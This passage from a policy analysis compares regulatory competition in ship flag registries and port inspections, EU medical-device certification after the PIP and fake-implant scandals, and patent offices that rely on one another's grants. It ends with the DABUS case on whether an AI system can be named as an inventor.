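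These figures reflect more than the quality of the registries. Inspectors choose ships by risk, and the risk score includes the flag's past record, so ships from a badly ranked flag get more attention. The mix of ships matters too. In 2025 inspectors detained general cargo ships in 6.8% of inspections, bulk carriers in 5.4% and container ships in 2.0%. Panama's maritime authority found that bulk carriers, general cargo ships and tankers over 15 years old accounted for more than 70% of its detentions between 2023 and mid-2025, as Lloyd's List reported. A flag that attracts old bulk carriers will do badly even if its supervision is average, although it could refuse to register them.

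The spread among classification societies is even wider. The Paris MoU counts the detentions for which a society was at least partly responsible. DNV, a large Norwegian society, had 26 in 18,350 inspections over three years, or about one in 700. The small societies that the report groups as "other" had 35 in 342, or about one in ten. This may be because poor ships gather at weak societies, which is what one would expect if owners look for lenient surveyors.

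There is less evidence on working conditions. Faults in health protection, medical care and welfare made up about 10% of those Paris inspectors found in 2025. In a late 2024 campaign on wages and employment contracts, they detained 30 of 3,863 ships for faults in these areas. The annual report does not break these faults down by flag, so it can't show whether the unions' complaint about open registries is justified.

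Ship losses are the outcome that matters most, but the available figures are more useful for judging inspections than flags. The Tokyo MoU, the Asia-Pacific counterpart of the Paris agreement, carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025. According to World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, the MoU reports a falling casualty rate that is strongly correlated with the detention rate, and takes this as proof that its inspections work. The pattern fits that explanation, but better ship design and navigation equipment could have reduced both rates even if inspections had no effect.

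### How much port inspections explain

Port inspections seem to have stopped standards from falling to the lowest level on offer. In *Flagging Standards* (2006), a book on shipping rules, the American political scientist DeSombre argues that owners and registries ended up in a race to the middle. States, international organisations and campaigners acted together to shut low-standard ships out of profitable trade, which cancelled much of the saving from a lax flag. Open registries came under pressure to raise their standards, while traditional maritime states lowered theirs somewhat by opening second registries with looser terms to keep shipowners from leaving. DeSombre's account explains movement in both directions, which neither a race to the bottom nor a steady improvement would.

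The book attributes only part of the improvement to port inspections. It also examines labour action against ships that break international labour standards, and trade restrictions on goods that ships obtained in breach of international agreements. Insurers and cargo owners have their own reasons to avoid bad ships. All these pressures grew over the same decades, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

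Panama's case shows the effect of the lists more directly. It was on the Paris grey list until the latest ranking. According to The Maritime Executive's *Big Three*, it returned to the white list by screening applications more strictly, improving its own inspections and checking high-risk ships before they reached Paris MoU ports. It also promised to stop registering tankers and bulk carriers over 15 years old. Panama lost about 5% of its tonnage in the process, which a registry that depends on fees would not accept without some benefit. It is less clear how much safer the ships became. Checking a ship just before it sails to Europe improves Panama's score there, but may do little for ships that trade elsewhere.

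Where a ship trades seems to matter. IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025* gives a detention rate of 9.07% in Black Sea ports in 2025, about twice the Paris rate. Inspectors may differ in strictness between regions, and older ships may work on shorter routes, but owners also have good reason to keep their worst ships away from the strictest ports.

Ratings from the International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' trade association, are more favorable. It grades flags on 19 criteria, including inspection results and the treaties they have ratified. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that none of the five largest open registries has more than one negative mark. Many of the criteria concern formal commitments, which cost less to meet than good maintenance.

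The Paris MoU's black list shrank from 14 flags in 2018 to 10 in the latest report, but the overall detention rate has risen for two years running and is well above its level just before the pandemic. The Paris MoU found no single type of fault behind the rise. Aging ships may be one cause, since the average ship is more than three years older than it was a decade ago.

### The last voyage

Port inspections work because owners want their ships to be able to return to the port. Owners about to scrap a ship have no future cargo to lose, so the threat of detention or a ban does little to deter them.

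Bangladesh, India and Pakistan took 84% of the ship tonnage sold for scrap in 2024, according to UNCTAD. Workers there often take ships apart on open beaches, where toxic materials endanger them and the shore. To prevent this, the EU's Ship Recycling Regulation requires owners of EU-flagged ships to scrap them at approved yards. As of early 2025, none of the 43 approved yards was in South Asia, and most of their capacity was in Türkiye.

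Because the regulation applies only to EU-flagged ships, an owner can escape it by changing the flag. The owner may sell the ship to an intermediary, which registers it somewhere cheap for a single voyage and then sells it to a breaker. The new flag state has no reason to look closely at a ship that will be scrapped within a few months, and the former EU flag state no longer has authority over it. The scrapping figures show that very little of the business goes where EU law would send it, but they don't show how many ships change flag for this purpose.

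Another EU rule, the Waste Shipment Regulation, applies whatever flag a ship flies. It bars hazardous waste from leaving EU ports for countries outside the OECD, and old ships count as hazardous waste because of the materials in them. Hakai Magazine's *How the Shipping Industry Sails through Legal Loopholes* followed four ships, the *Cecilie*, the *Clara*, the *Thomas* and the *Claes*, that ended up on a beach in India. Three of them had sailed from Spain. The *Claes* had gone to a company with two employees and a Caribbean address that people associate with shell companies. The rule depends on the port of departure, which is harder to change than a flag, but officials still have to show that a working ship is on its way to be scrapped, and an owner can say it is leaving to pick up cargo.

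A treaty that regulates recycling yards as well as ships may make it somewhat harder to avoid the rules by changing flags, because a yard in India stays under Indian jurisdiction whatever flag a ship flies. The Hong Kong Convention, which took effect in June 2025, requires safe and environmentally sound recycling. UNCTAD expected yards in India and Bangladesh to comply from the start and those in Pakistan to progress more slowly. But the convention is less strict than the EU's rules, so owners of EU-flagged ships still have a reason to switch to another flag.

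### Sanctioned oil and false flags

Some tankers avoid strict ports for their whole working lives. After Western governments capped the price of Russian crude oil at the end of 2022, a "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers grew up to carry oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela despite sanctions. The insurer Allianz, cited by Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, put it at about 600 tankers, or 17% of the world's tanker fleet, and linked it to more than 50 incidents. These ships rarely enter foreign ports and often transfer oil between ships at sea. A coastal state has few powers over ships that are only sailing past.

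A flag can avoid a bad ranking by attracting ships that rarely call at ports where they would be inspected, as Gabon has done. In 2018 it authorised Intershipping Services, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, to run its registry, and by 2024 the shadow fleet had made the registry the fastest-growing in the world by tonnage. The EU and Britain sanctioned the company in July 2025, apparently without changing how it operated. Yet Paris MoU inspectors boarded Gabonese ships only twice in 2025 and detained neither. That is too few inspections for Gabon to appear on the white, grey or black list.

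Cavalcanti de Mello Filho calls such registries "flags of deceit", a term from the shipping newspaper *Lloyd's List*. The older complaint was that small states could not control their ships, but these states do not want to. The argument is that a state that knowingly shelters the shadow fleet gives up the right to stop others from acting against its ships, although the ships keep their nationality. Hosts could then refuse to recognize the worst flags without reopening every registration. But someone would have to prove that a registry was unwilling and not just careless, and the argument would have to overcome the *Saiga* judgment, which treated a report to the flag state as the only remedy for poor control.

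So far, governments have relied on pressure. Several registries struck off sanctioned tankers, and the owners applied elsewhere, a form of repeat application known as flag hopping. It peaked in 2025, according to *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform* (2025) by RUSI, a British defence and security institute. As willing registries became scarce, many owners turned to false ones, businesses that sell registration papers in the name of a state that has not authorised them and sometimes has no international registry. The Democratic Republic of the Congo first raised the problem at the IMO in 2017, when it reported about 73 ships using its flag fraudulently, according to the IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships*.

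The numbers have since grown much larger. More than 300 tankers in the shadow fleet moved to fraudulent flags during 2025, according to the ship-tracking company Windward (2026). USM's *Analysts* reports, from Windward's data, that about 285 tankers were broadcasting the flag of a false or unknown registry at the end of that year. They most often claimed the flag of Guinea (51 tankers), followed by that of the Netherlands Antilles (45), which ceased to exist as a country in 2010. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air identified 113 shadow vessels that sailed under false flags between January and September 2025. They carried 11 million tonnes of oil worth $5.4 billion, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Major Reform of Ship Registration Process* (2026).

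20Cube's *False flag vessel operations reach record levels in 2026* (2026) reports that the IMO's database listed 470 falsely flagged ships of all kinds at the end of 2025 and 580 by the middle of 2026. When the count had reached 529, 356 of the ships had no classification society, according to Marine Insight's *IMO Identifies 529 False-Flagged Ships Ahead Of Key Legal Sub-Committee Meeting*. None of the usual inspectors, whether flag state, surveyor or port inspector, was checking the hulls of those 356 ships.

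The IMO responded to this in its 2026 guidelines. It advised registries to confirm a ship's identity and ownership, require proof that the last registry has deleted it, and put tools online that let anyone check a certificate. This should help honest registries that criminals impersonate or deceive. But the guidelines are voluntary and leave each state free to decide which ships it accepts, so they will do little about a registry that wants the business.

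A ship flying a false flag is stateless, so no flag state protects it and foreign navies may board it. Western forces seized or stopped nine such tankers in about eight weeks around the start of 2026 (Schuler, 2026, *Western Seizures Drive Sanctioned Tankers Back to Russian Registry*). Owners responded quickly by switching to the Russian flag. Windward had counted nearly 70 shadow-fleet tankers making the switch since May 2025, 40 of them after the seizures began in December, and expected at least 120 more to follow.

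According to RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?* (2026), Russia previously benefited from avoiding direct responsibility for these old tankers carrying its oil. It has now had to accept that responsibility, which makes it easier to hold Russia to account if one spills its cargo. But the ships again have a valid nationality that other states must recognise, and some have sailed through the English Channel with a military escort.

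## What happened when medical device makers could choose their certifier?

Before an artificial hip or a pacemaker goes on sale in the EU, a notified body must certify it. The maker chooses and pays this company, which can be in any member state, whereas a shipowner who wants an easier regime has to choose a country. National authorities supervise notified bodies but do not approve the implants themselves.

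In 2013 the EU had more than 70 bodies that could certify medical devices. The MP Andrew Miller told the House of Commons that a maker rejected by one could apply to another, and that the first refusal was treated as a commercial secret (Hansard, 2013). His committee had heard no criticism of the six British bodies but some concern about those elsewhere. Miller said nobody knew how widespread this forum shopping was.

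The rules also gave the assessors wide discretion. In evidence to the committee, BMJ (2012), the British medical journal, said that notified bodies decided for themselves how much clinical data to ask for, even for the riskiest devices. A maker could often avoid a trial by arguing that its product was equivalent to one already on sale. *How Lobbying Blocked European Safety Checks For Dangerous Medical Implants*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, describes an all-metal hip from the American firm Zimmer that obtained its European certificate this way in 2003. Jürgen Thoma, a German engineer, received the hip in 2005. It shed metal debris into the tissue and bone around it, and surgeons replaced it four years later. In 2018 a German judge ruled that the hip should not have been on the market, and Zimmer appealed.

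Saudi Arabia, India, Singapore and much of Latin America also admit devices certified in Europe with little or no further scrutiny. A poor decision by one European certifier can therefore affect patients whose governments have no say in who supervises that certifier.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants, and TÜV Rheinland, a large German firm, certified them. The approved design used a medical-grade gel, but PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. In France alone, more than 18,600 women had their PIP implants removed, according to ICIJ.

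TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and examined the design file. It visited the company eight times between November 1998 and March 2008 and announced every visit. In that time it never went through the business records or had an implant tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, whom a French court later convicted of fraud, admitted telling staff to hide the truth from the auditors. Purchase records could have raised suspicion, because the company was buying too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

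Miller called the affair a deliberate fraud, not a failure of the regulatory system, though the committee also took it as a reason for unannounced audits. That weakens Miller's claim, because inspections are supposed to catch fraud, and a company that knows the date of the next visit can prepare for it.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the European Court of Justice what EU law required of a certifier. The European court ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017) that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, the notified body must do whatever is necessary to carry out its obligations.

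That duty is of limited use against a maker who is hiding something, because the maker controls most of what the certifier sees. The Court also held that the directive's aim of protecting patients did not in itself entitle them to damages from a negligent certifier, and left that question to national law. The German court then rejected Schmitt's claim, while the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent towards victims who sued in France.

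A certifier therefore faces much stronger pressure from device makers than from patients. The maker pays its fees and can switch to another certifier at once, while a patient can only sue, years later, in a country whose courts may not hear the claim.

### The invented hip

In 2012 reporters from the BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as makers of a new all-metal hip, the Changi TMH. They had modelled it on a product that its maker had recalled for safety reasons, and their file stated that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body. They approached 14 notified bodies in five countries. According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), which carries the BMJ's summary, the bodies competed on price, speed and their clients' success rates. Quotes for a certificate ranged from €2,750 to €50,000.

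Only four of the 14 bodies raised concerns about the implant, according to Mesh Medical Device News Desk. The reporters also approached several bodies at a time, which the rules did not allow.

The reporters made their full application to EVPU in Slovakia. It provisionally approved the hip design, and its staff said they were willing to "cross the line" and advise the maker, which assessors are not supposed to do. ITC, in the Czech Republic, also gave provisional approval, and it made its fee depend on whether the hip passed, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. An official there told the reporters that ITC was on the side of manufacturers, not patients. Two Turkish bodies offered to relax requirements to save time. A Hungarian body said its clients rarely, if ever, failed.

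*Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a sales meeting in Seoul where a Korean company presented itself as the exclusive partner of a Czech notified body. The company said it had more than 1,000 clients and did all the work for Asian applicants. Czech officials were responsible to the rest of the EU for certificates whose preparatory work, by this account, was done some 8,000 kilometres away.

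The notified bodies disputed what this proved. ITC said it had complied with the law. SGS, another of the certifiers, said its technical review would have caught the problem with an all-metal hip and the product would not have received a CE mark, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. A Hungarian inquiry found that the country's notified bodies had issued no certificate, signed no contract and made no offer, according to the Hungarian government's *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*. Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, pointed to a code of conduct that it had made mandatory for signatories (*Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article*, 2015).

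SGS has a point about the early conversations, since salespeople are usually more accommodating than the engineers who read the file. That defense does not apply to EVPU, which had the file and approved the design in it. But nobody issued a final certificate, and reporters picked the 14 bodies for a story rather than at random. The test showed that a maker with a dangerous hip could quickly find a willing assessor, but not how many of the 70 or more bodies would have certified the hip.

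### The fruit net

Two years later Jet Schouten, a reporter for the Dutch consumer programme *Radar*, took the plastic net from a bag of mandarin oranges and offered it to certifiers as a vaginal mesh, an implant that supports weakened tissue in the pelvis. Schouten's file claimed that the net was similar to existing products, all of which had known safety problems and one of which was not a vaginal mesh. It also stated that about one woman in three would suffer permanent injury. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Under the skin of ICIJ's Implant Files* (2018), Schouten haggled with the certifiers by telling each that a rival had offered a better price.

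ICIJ (2019) reports that three notified bodies reviewed the application and none flagged a safety concern. Schouten recalled that they pointed out only a few easily fixed faults, such as missing translations. The one serious obstacle was the factory inspection required for a certificate, because no factory existed.

TÜV Austria gave a very different account in a letter to the programme, *Rectificatie televisie-uitzending 'Radar', 1-12 & 8-12-2014* (2014). It said it had raised 14 objections, including that the risk management file was missing, that no document showed how the product met the essential requirements, and that the clinical evaluation was too poor for a medical expert to start reading. According to the letter, its staff handed over the list in the meeting that the hidden camera recorded, and the full assessment, which would have taken at least 80 working hours, never began.

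Both accounts can be largely true. TÜV Austria conceded that most of its objections were about form, and its list of the most important ones omits the injury rate. A reviewer who notices that the risk file is missing but not that a third of patients will be harmed is still checking whether the documents are there, not what they contain. Even so, the programme's evidence did not fully support its claim that the net could have received a CE mark.

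In the letter, TÜV Austria also said in its own defence that only one in 250 of its certification processes had ended without a certificate, because makers normally correct the faults and continue. If that is typical, outsiders can learn very little from refusals, and a maker seldom needs to apply elsewhere. Some corrections make the product safer and others only complete the paperwork, but the certificate looks the same in both cases.

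BSI, the large British notified body, also appeared in the broadcast. It replied in Radar's *Reactie* that the reporters had filmed one of its training courses and edited the footage misleadingly. But BSI added that it had learned from clients transferring from other notified bodies that a few of those bodies applied the requirements unevenly, and that it had pressed the British regulator to act.

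The day after the first broadcast, an MP held up a net of mandarins in the Dutch parliament and asked the health minister, Edith Schippers, to add a Dutch test for implants that already had a European certificate. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*, Schippers called the broadcast's findings unacceptable and said that notified bodies differed in quality and expertise. But she said an extra test would not hold up under European rules. The Netherlands believed that high-risk implants needed a clinical study, but it had to admit products that came with a literature review instead. Schippers could still set up a register of implants, which helps to find patients after something has gone wrong.

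### Devices approved first in Europe or first in America

Safety records can show how often the failures exposed by stings happen. The obvious comparison is with the United States, where a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides which devices may be sold and makers have nowhere else to apply. American firms have often launched in Europe first because approval there was quicker.

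Nanostim, a pacemaker without the usual wires to the heart, is one such device. Its European certificate was based on tests in 30 sheep and in 33 patients over 90 days, according to ICIJ's *Medical Devices Harm Patients Worldwide As Governments Fail On Safety*. Within months of the launch, the maker disclosed that six of 147 patients in a European trial had suffered a perforated heart muscle and that two had died. Batteries then began to fail, and the maker recalled the device in 2016. By then doctors had implanted 1,423 of them worldwide, according to *Nanostim-leadless pacemaker* (2018).

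The most careful comparison of rates is a 2016 BMJ study by Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, who followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010. Of the 232 approved first in Europe, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, against 14% of the 77 approved first in America. After adjusting for differences between the devices, they estimated that the Europe-first group had 2.9 times the risk of the America-first group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

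The interval is wide because only 11 of the America-first devices had problems. An alert can mean anything from a label change to surgery to remove the implant. Makers also decided where to launch, so they may have sent their least tested products to Europe. Forum shopping predicts this, so it isn't a reason to dismiss the result, but the same device might not have been three times safer if its maker had started in America. The study also compares two whole systems, with different evidence rules as well as different assessors, so it can't isolate the effect of letting makers choose.

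Studies by the Boston Consulting Group found the opposite, that recall rates in Europe and America were almost identical. The European Commission relied on them in 2012 when it decided against a central regulator. ICIJ reports that industry lobby groups had paid for the studies. A more basic weakness is that a device is recalled only if somebody notices the harm, so a system that is slow to notice failures will have fewer recalls than it should. An Australian register picked up problems with one metal hip implant in 2007, and Australia withdrew it in 2009, but British authorities learned of the problem only in 2010.

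Also in 2012, the FDA published a list of a dozen unsafe or ineffective devices that Europe had approved and it had not. Most of them later left the European market. But a list of Europe's mistakes can't show which system is better. American industry representatives complained at the time that high-risk devices reached patients in the US three years later than patients in Europe, and some American patients would have benefited from getting them sooner.

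The FDA was not strict about every device, either. Fewer than 5% of the devices it reviews go through its full procedure, and most of the others only have to be substantially equivalent to something already on sale. Researchers at the University of Oxford traced 61 surgical meshes on the American market back through chains of equivalence claims to two products, from 1985 and 1996. They found no new clinical trial data for any of the 61 at the time of approval.

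### Lenient states or paid certifiers?

The best evidence against particular states is what happened once outsiders began to check their work. After the PIP scandal, the EU agreed on a joint action plan, and Regulation 920/2013 made joint assessments part of the law. Experts from the Commission and other member states visited each notified body together with the national authority that had appointed it. By December 2014, Schippers told the Dutch parliament, ten notified bodies had lost the right to approve devices, about one in eight of the 70 to 80 operating at the start. The national authorities could have acted against these bodies on their own but mostly had not.

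Yet the worst cases did not come from those bodies. PIP's certifier was German, and Germany is not generally seen as a lenient state. A German notified body had also certified a pelvic mesh made by AMI. That body opened its own investigation after a European working group had assessed such products, and the mesh lost its certificate in December 2019, according to a letter from the Dutch health inspectorate, IGJ. The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, examined the technical files of nine pelvic meshes in use in the Netherlands and concluded that they did not properly substantiate the products' safety and performance. This finding is stronger evidence than the fruit net because the meshes were real products with valid certificates.

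The same rules let all of these assessors accept equivalence in place of trials, and a strict state could not demand more. In the United States, a single public authority that did not compete for customers also accepted much the same kind of argument for meshes. So a good part of the failure would have happened without any lenient state, and some of it without any paid certifier.

On this evidence, lenient states probably account for the smaller part of the known harm. Much of it came from weak rules on clinical evidence and from certifiers, in strict and lenient countries alike, that treated makers as customers and checked their paperwork rather than their devices. The French medical journal Prescrire argued that this conflict of interest made the certifiers, known as notified bodies, unfit to assess high-risk devices.

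Lenient states may still affect more certificates than the ones they issue. Schouten's haggling worked by reminding each certifier that it had competitors. If a certifier in a strict state loosens its checks because a client could go to Slovakia, the resulting certificate still comes from the strict state. The New York emissions stations loosened their checks when rivals opened nearby, but nobody has measured this effect for medical devices. Measuring it would require data on refusals and transfers, which were confidential. UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical implants* reports that Miller's committee had asked for a public record of every approach a maker made to any notified body, so that forum shopping would be visible.

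### Stricter designation and the queue

A central regulator would have dealt with both lenient states and paid certifiers. In 2008 the Commission suggested moving the assessment of high-risk devices to the European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs. Makers and notified bodies firmly opposed this, while doctors, academics and patients largely supported it. Of 200 responses to the consultation, 117 came from industry, notified bodies, consultants and experts, and 33 from health workers and academics. In 2012 the Commission dropped the plan as too costly and kept the notified bodies, with much closer supervision.

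Regulation 2017/745 took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. Every notified body that wanted to keep certifying devices had to apply again and pass a joint assessment. The national authority still decides whether to designate a body, but it must take the other states' recommendation into account. Once designated, a notified body must visit each maker of higher-risk devices unannounced at least once every five years, which would have made PIP's fraud harder to hide. A maker must also disclose any earlier refusal when it applies, so the next assessor knows about it.

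For certain high-risk devices, an independent expert panel can also review the notified body's work. The panel can't block a certificate, but a notified body that doesn't follow the panel's advice must give a full justification, according to a 2024 panel document on another pacemaker without wires (EMA (2024)).

All this sharply reduced the number of notified bodies. There were 58 in 2018, according to PMLive's *Medical devices probe uncovers need for "drastic regulatory changes"*. The first qualified under the new regulation in January 2019 (Tweede Kamer, 2019), and only about 20 had qualified when the regulation took effect. The number has since recovered to around 50. Some of the bodies that disappeared were small firms that merged or found qualifying too expensive, so not all of those lost were bad certifiers.

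Meanwhile, makers needed new certificates for products that had been on sale for years. According to the Commission, about 21,400 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024. By October 2022, makers had filed 8,120 applications under the new regulation, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. An approval typically took more than a year. Hospitals risked losing devices with no known faults, and children's heart specialists warned that makers were discontinuing products that sold in small numbers, such as catheters for newborns.

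The EU responded by postponing the deadline. Regulation 2023/607 lets makers who applied in time keep selling on their old certificates until the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. A letter from the notified body confirms their application. The stricter designation of assessors has therefore extended thousands of certificates that the old assessors issued under the old rules.

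In theory, the shortage made notified bodies more independent, because one with a waiting list has little need to be lenient to keep applicants. The pressure to be lenient returns if capacity grows faster than demand, and the added independence doesn't help a small firm that can't find an assessor.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision meant mainly to cut costs and delays. Certificates would no longer expire automatically after five years; notified bodies would instead review them periodically, with more attention to riskier devices. Makers could also rely more often on evidence other than new clinical studies. Fewer routine renewals would free assessors to look at new products, and resubmitting the same file for renewal probably protects few patients. The change to evidence requirements needs more care, because notified bodies in strict and lenient states alike approved the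 hips and meshes on thin evidence. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the proposal before it can become law.

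## What happens when patent offices rely on one another's grants?

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for up to 20 years, but only in the territory it covers. Before granting one, most large patent offices check that the invention is new, that it would not have been obvious to a specialist, and that the application explains it properly. Examiners can reasonably disagree about what is obvious. Firms often apply to patent the same invention in several countries, and patent offices publish the outcomes, so researchers can count how often examiners reach different decisions on it. Researchers could not do this for medical devices, because certifiers kept their refusals confidential.

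### How much one office takes from another

The European Patent Office (EPO) examines an application once for all its member states. If it grants the patent, the owner validates it in chosen states, mostly by paying fees and sometimes by filing a translation. National offices do not examine the invention again. The procedure now serves 40 member states, one extension state (Bosnia and Herzegovina) and five validation states outside the organisation, according to the EPO's *Republic of Moldova joins European Patent Organisation as 40th member state*. For its members, the EPO works like the common food agency of Australia and New Zealand, since no other office can issue a European patent.

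The validation states are closer to recognition in the ordinary sense. Morocco's agreement took effect in 2015, and Tunisia, Cambodia, Georgia and Laos followed. The EPO's *Validation states* also lists Costa Rica and Angola, which have signed agreements that are not yet in force, and Moldova, which had one until it became a full member in June 2026. If the applicant requests validation and pays a fee, the European patent has legal effect in a state such as Cambodia. The recognition is one-way, since the EPO does not accept Cambodia's patents in return. Cambodia also chose which office to trust, so patents granted by a lenient office elsewhere can't take effect there through this agreement.

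Some jurisdictions register foreign patents instead. Hong Kong, for instance, checks only the paperwork before registering a patent granted by the Chinese or British office, or by the EPO for Britain. It, too, names the offices it relies on.

The Patent Prosecution Highway involves much less reliance. It began in 2006 as a trial between the American and Japanese offices and now includes more than 40, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. Once one office has allowed a claim, one of the numbered sentences that define what a patent covers, the applicant can ask another office to move the matching application to the front of its queue. The second office can use the first one's work but still examines the claim under its own law. Duan et al. (2023) explain in *International Patent Cooperation, Patent Prosecution Highway Agreements, and Export Product Quality* that offices join mainly to reduce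 their backlogs. Lawyers and patent managers at five companies said that the highway made it harder to seek broader claims in some countries and narrower claims in others, according to Managing IP's *Prosecution highway drives filing efficiencies but hinders claim flexibility*.

### The same invention in five offices

The largest comparison, *Low-Quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder* (de Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues, 2021), covers 408,133 inventions that firms filed between 2000 and 2006 in at least two of the five biggest patent offices (the American, European, Japanese, Korean and Chinese). For 31% of them, at least one office granted a patent and at least one refused.

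An office may refuse what another grants because it has a higher standard, or because one of the two made a mistake. The study uses a statistical model to separate these causes. Each invention has a merit *c*, which is the same everywhere, and each office has a standard *s*. An office grants the patent if *c* is at least *s* + *e*, where *e* is a random error that represents the examiner's judgment. If *e* follows a standard normal distribution, the chance of a grant is Φ(*c* − *s*), where Φ gives the share of that distribution below a value. The full model also adjusts for the number of claims, the filing route, and whether the applicant was local. Offices generally favoured local applicants, perhaps out of prejudice or because firms try harder to get a patent in their home market.

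The estimated standards were 0 for China (the baseline), 0.90 for the United States, 1.21 for Korea, 1.84 for the EPO and 2.40 for Japan. Without the adjustments, a weak invention with a merit of 2 would have a 98% chance of getting a patent in China, 86% in the United States, 56% at the EPO and 34% in Japan.

The table shows what share of each office's patents another office refused, and the model's explanation. All figures except the grant rate are percentages of the patents that the office granted.

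| Office | Grant rate | Refused by at least one other office | Because this office's standard is lower | Because this office misapplied its own standard | Because another office made a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 72% | 13.9% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| EPO | 77% | 21.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| Korea | 84% | 25.7% | 14.2% | 2.5% | 9.0% |
| United States | 91% | 25.2% | 19.2% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
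| China | 96% | 26.9% | 16.8% | 0.2% | 9.9% |

Different standards explain about two thirds of all the conflicting outcomes, and mistakes explain the rest. China's office almost never granted a patent that failed its own standard, because so few inventions fell below it. Japan's office did so most often, because its standard was the strictest. An auditor who checked only whether each office followed its own rules would therefore rank the most lenient office best and the strictest one worst. The same problem could arise in any recognition system that checks whether assessors follow their own rules without comparing their decisions on the same product.

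Only 3% of the applications in China came from local applicants, so the figures show little about how its office treated Chinese firms, and its practice may have changed since. The model assumes that examiners' errors are independent and that examiners are right on average. If all five offices missed the same earlier publication and granted the patent, the model would count all five decisions as correct.

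Palangkaraya, Webster and Jensen (2011), in *Misclassification between Patent Offices*, used a different method, comparing European and Japanese decisions with a proxy for how inventive each application was. They estimated that an application that deserved a patent had a 6.1% chance of refusal, and one that deserved refusal had a 9.8% chance of a grant. These are two of the world's stricter offices, and 9.8% is about five times the error rate used for strict authorities in the earlier arithmetic.

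Applicants refused by one patent office often succeed at another. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports that Lemley and Sampat (2012) found the American office patented 525 (60%) of 869 inventions that the EPO had rejected. They also found that the outcome depended significantly on which American examiner handled the application. *The Patent Lottery* (2026) notes that more experienced examiners granted more patents and cited fewer earlier publications. Applicants can't choose their examiner, so this variation adds luck but gives weak applicants no easy way to exploit it.

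Applicants in the five-office study did not seem to take their weakest inventions to the most lenient office. The average merit of applications was similar at all five, between 3.6 and 3.8. The sample leaves out inventions that firms filed in only one country, which would show such choices most clearly. But firms have little to gain from seeking out a lenient office if the markets they care about are elsewhere, because a national patent has no force abroad.

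### Does reliance pass on mistakes?

Validation passes on every mistake in the original grant, because nobody examines the invention again. According to its quality report for 2025, the EPO audited a sample of its own grants that year and found no problem affecting validity in 88.8% of them. Grants with problems like those in the other 11.2% take effect in Morocco and Cambodia in the same way as sound ones. Those countries may still be better off, since a small office that examined everything itself could easily make more mistakes.

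The effect of the highway is harder to judge. The American office allowed 84% of highway applications and 53% of others, according to an undated article on IPWatchdog, an American patent news site. IPWatchdog (2019) also found a higher rate for highway applications in the office's fiscal 2019 figures. Examiners may be deferring to their foreign colleagues, but independent examiners would also allow more highway applications, since the claims have already survived one examination. Inventions that firms file in several countries also tend to do well. The American office granted 91% of those in the five-office study, nearly all of which were filed before the highway existed, although that study may count refusals differently.

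There seems to be no published study comparing how often courts later cancel highway patents and ordinary ones, which would be a direct test. Research on examiners' workloads gives some reason for concern. Frakes and Wasserman (2014) found that halving the time for each application raised grant rates by 9 to 19 percentage points, even with the same examiner and the same written standard. Their later work found that the extra patents were of below-average quality. The highway exists partly to save examiners' time. Skipping a second search does no harm if it would have found the same documents, but a second search sometimes finds what the first one missed, and skipping it makes the two offices' errors overlap.

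### The patent that named an AI as inventor

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, built an AI system called DABUS and applied for patents around the world with DABUS as the inventor and himself as the owner. The EPO refused one application, for a food container, in January 2020, reasoning that an inventor acquires rights and an AI system has no legal personality to hold them. The American office refused it that April because US law refers to inventors as people and treats invention as a mental act.

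South Africa granted the patent in July 2021. According to The Conversation, its office checks only whether applicants have submitted the right forms and completed them properly, so nobody there had assessed whether the container was new or obvious either. Some lawyers thought the grant was an oversight. Thaldar and Naidoo (2021) defended it in *AI inventorship*. They pointed out that an application must still name an inventor who has died, although a dead person can't hold rights, and that under ordinary property law the owner of a thing also owns what it produces. An Australian judge accepted similar reasoning a few days after the grant.

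That ruling did not last, and the Australian application ended in the country's top court, according to Managing IP's *Australia’s top court kills DABUS and landmark AI inventor ruling*. The UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that only people can be inventors. Offices in Canada, South Korea, China, New Zealand and Brazil have also refused the applications, and Thaler is appealing, according to the Artificial Inventor Project, which runs the applications. The project also lists patents in Germany and Switzerland, but courts in both countries had required a human inventor.

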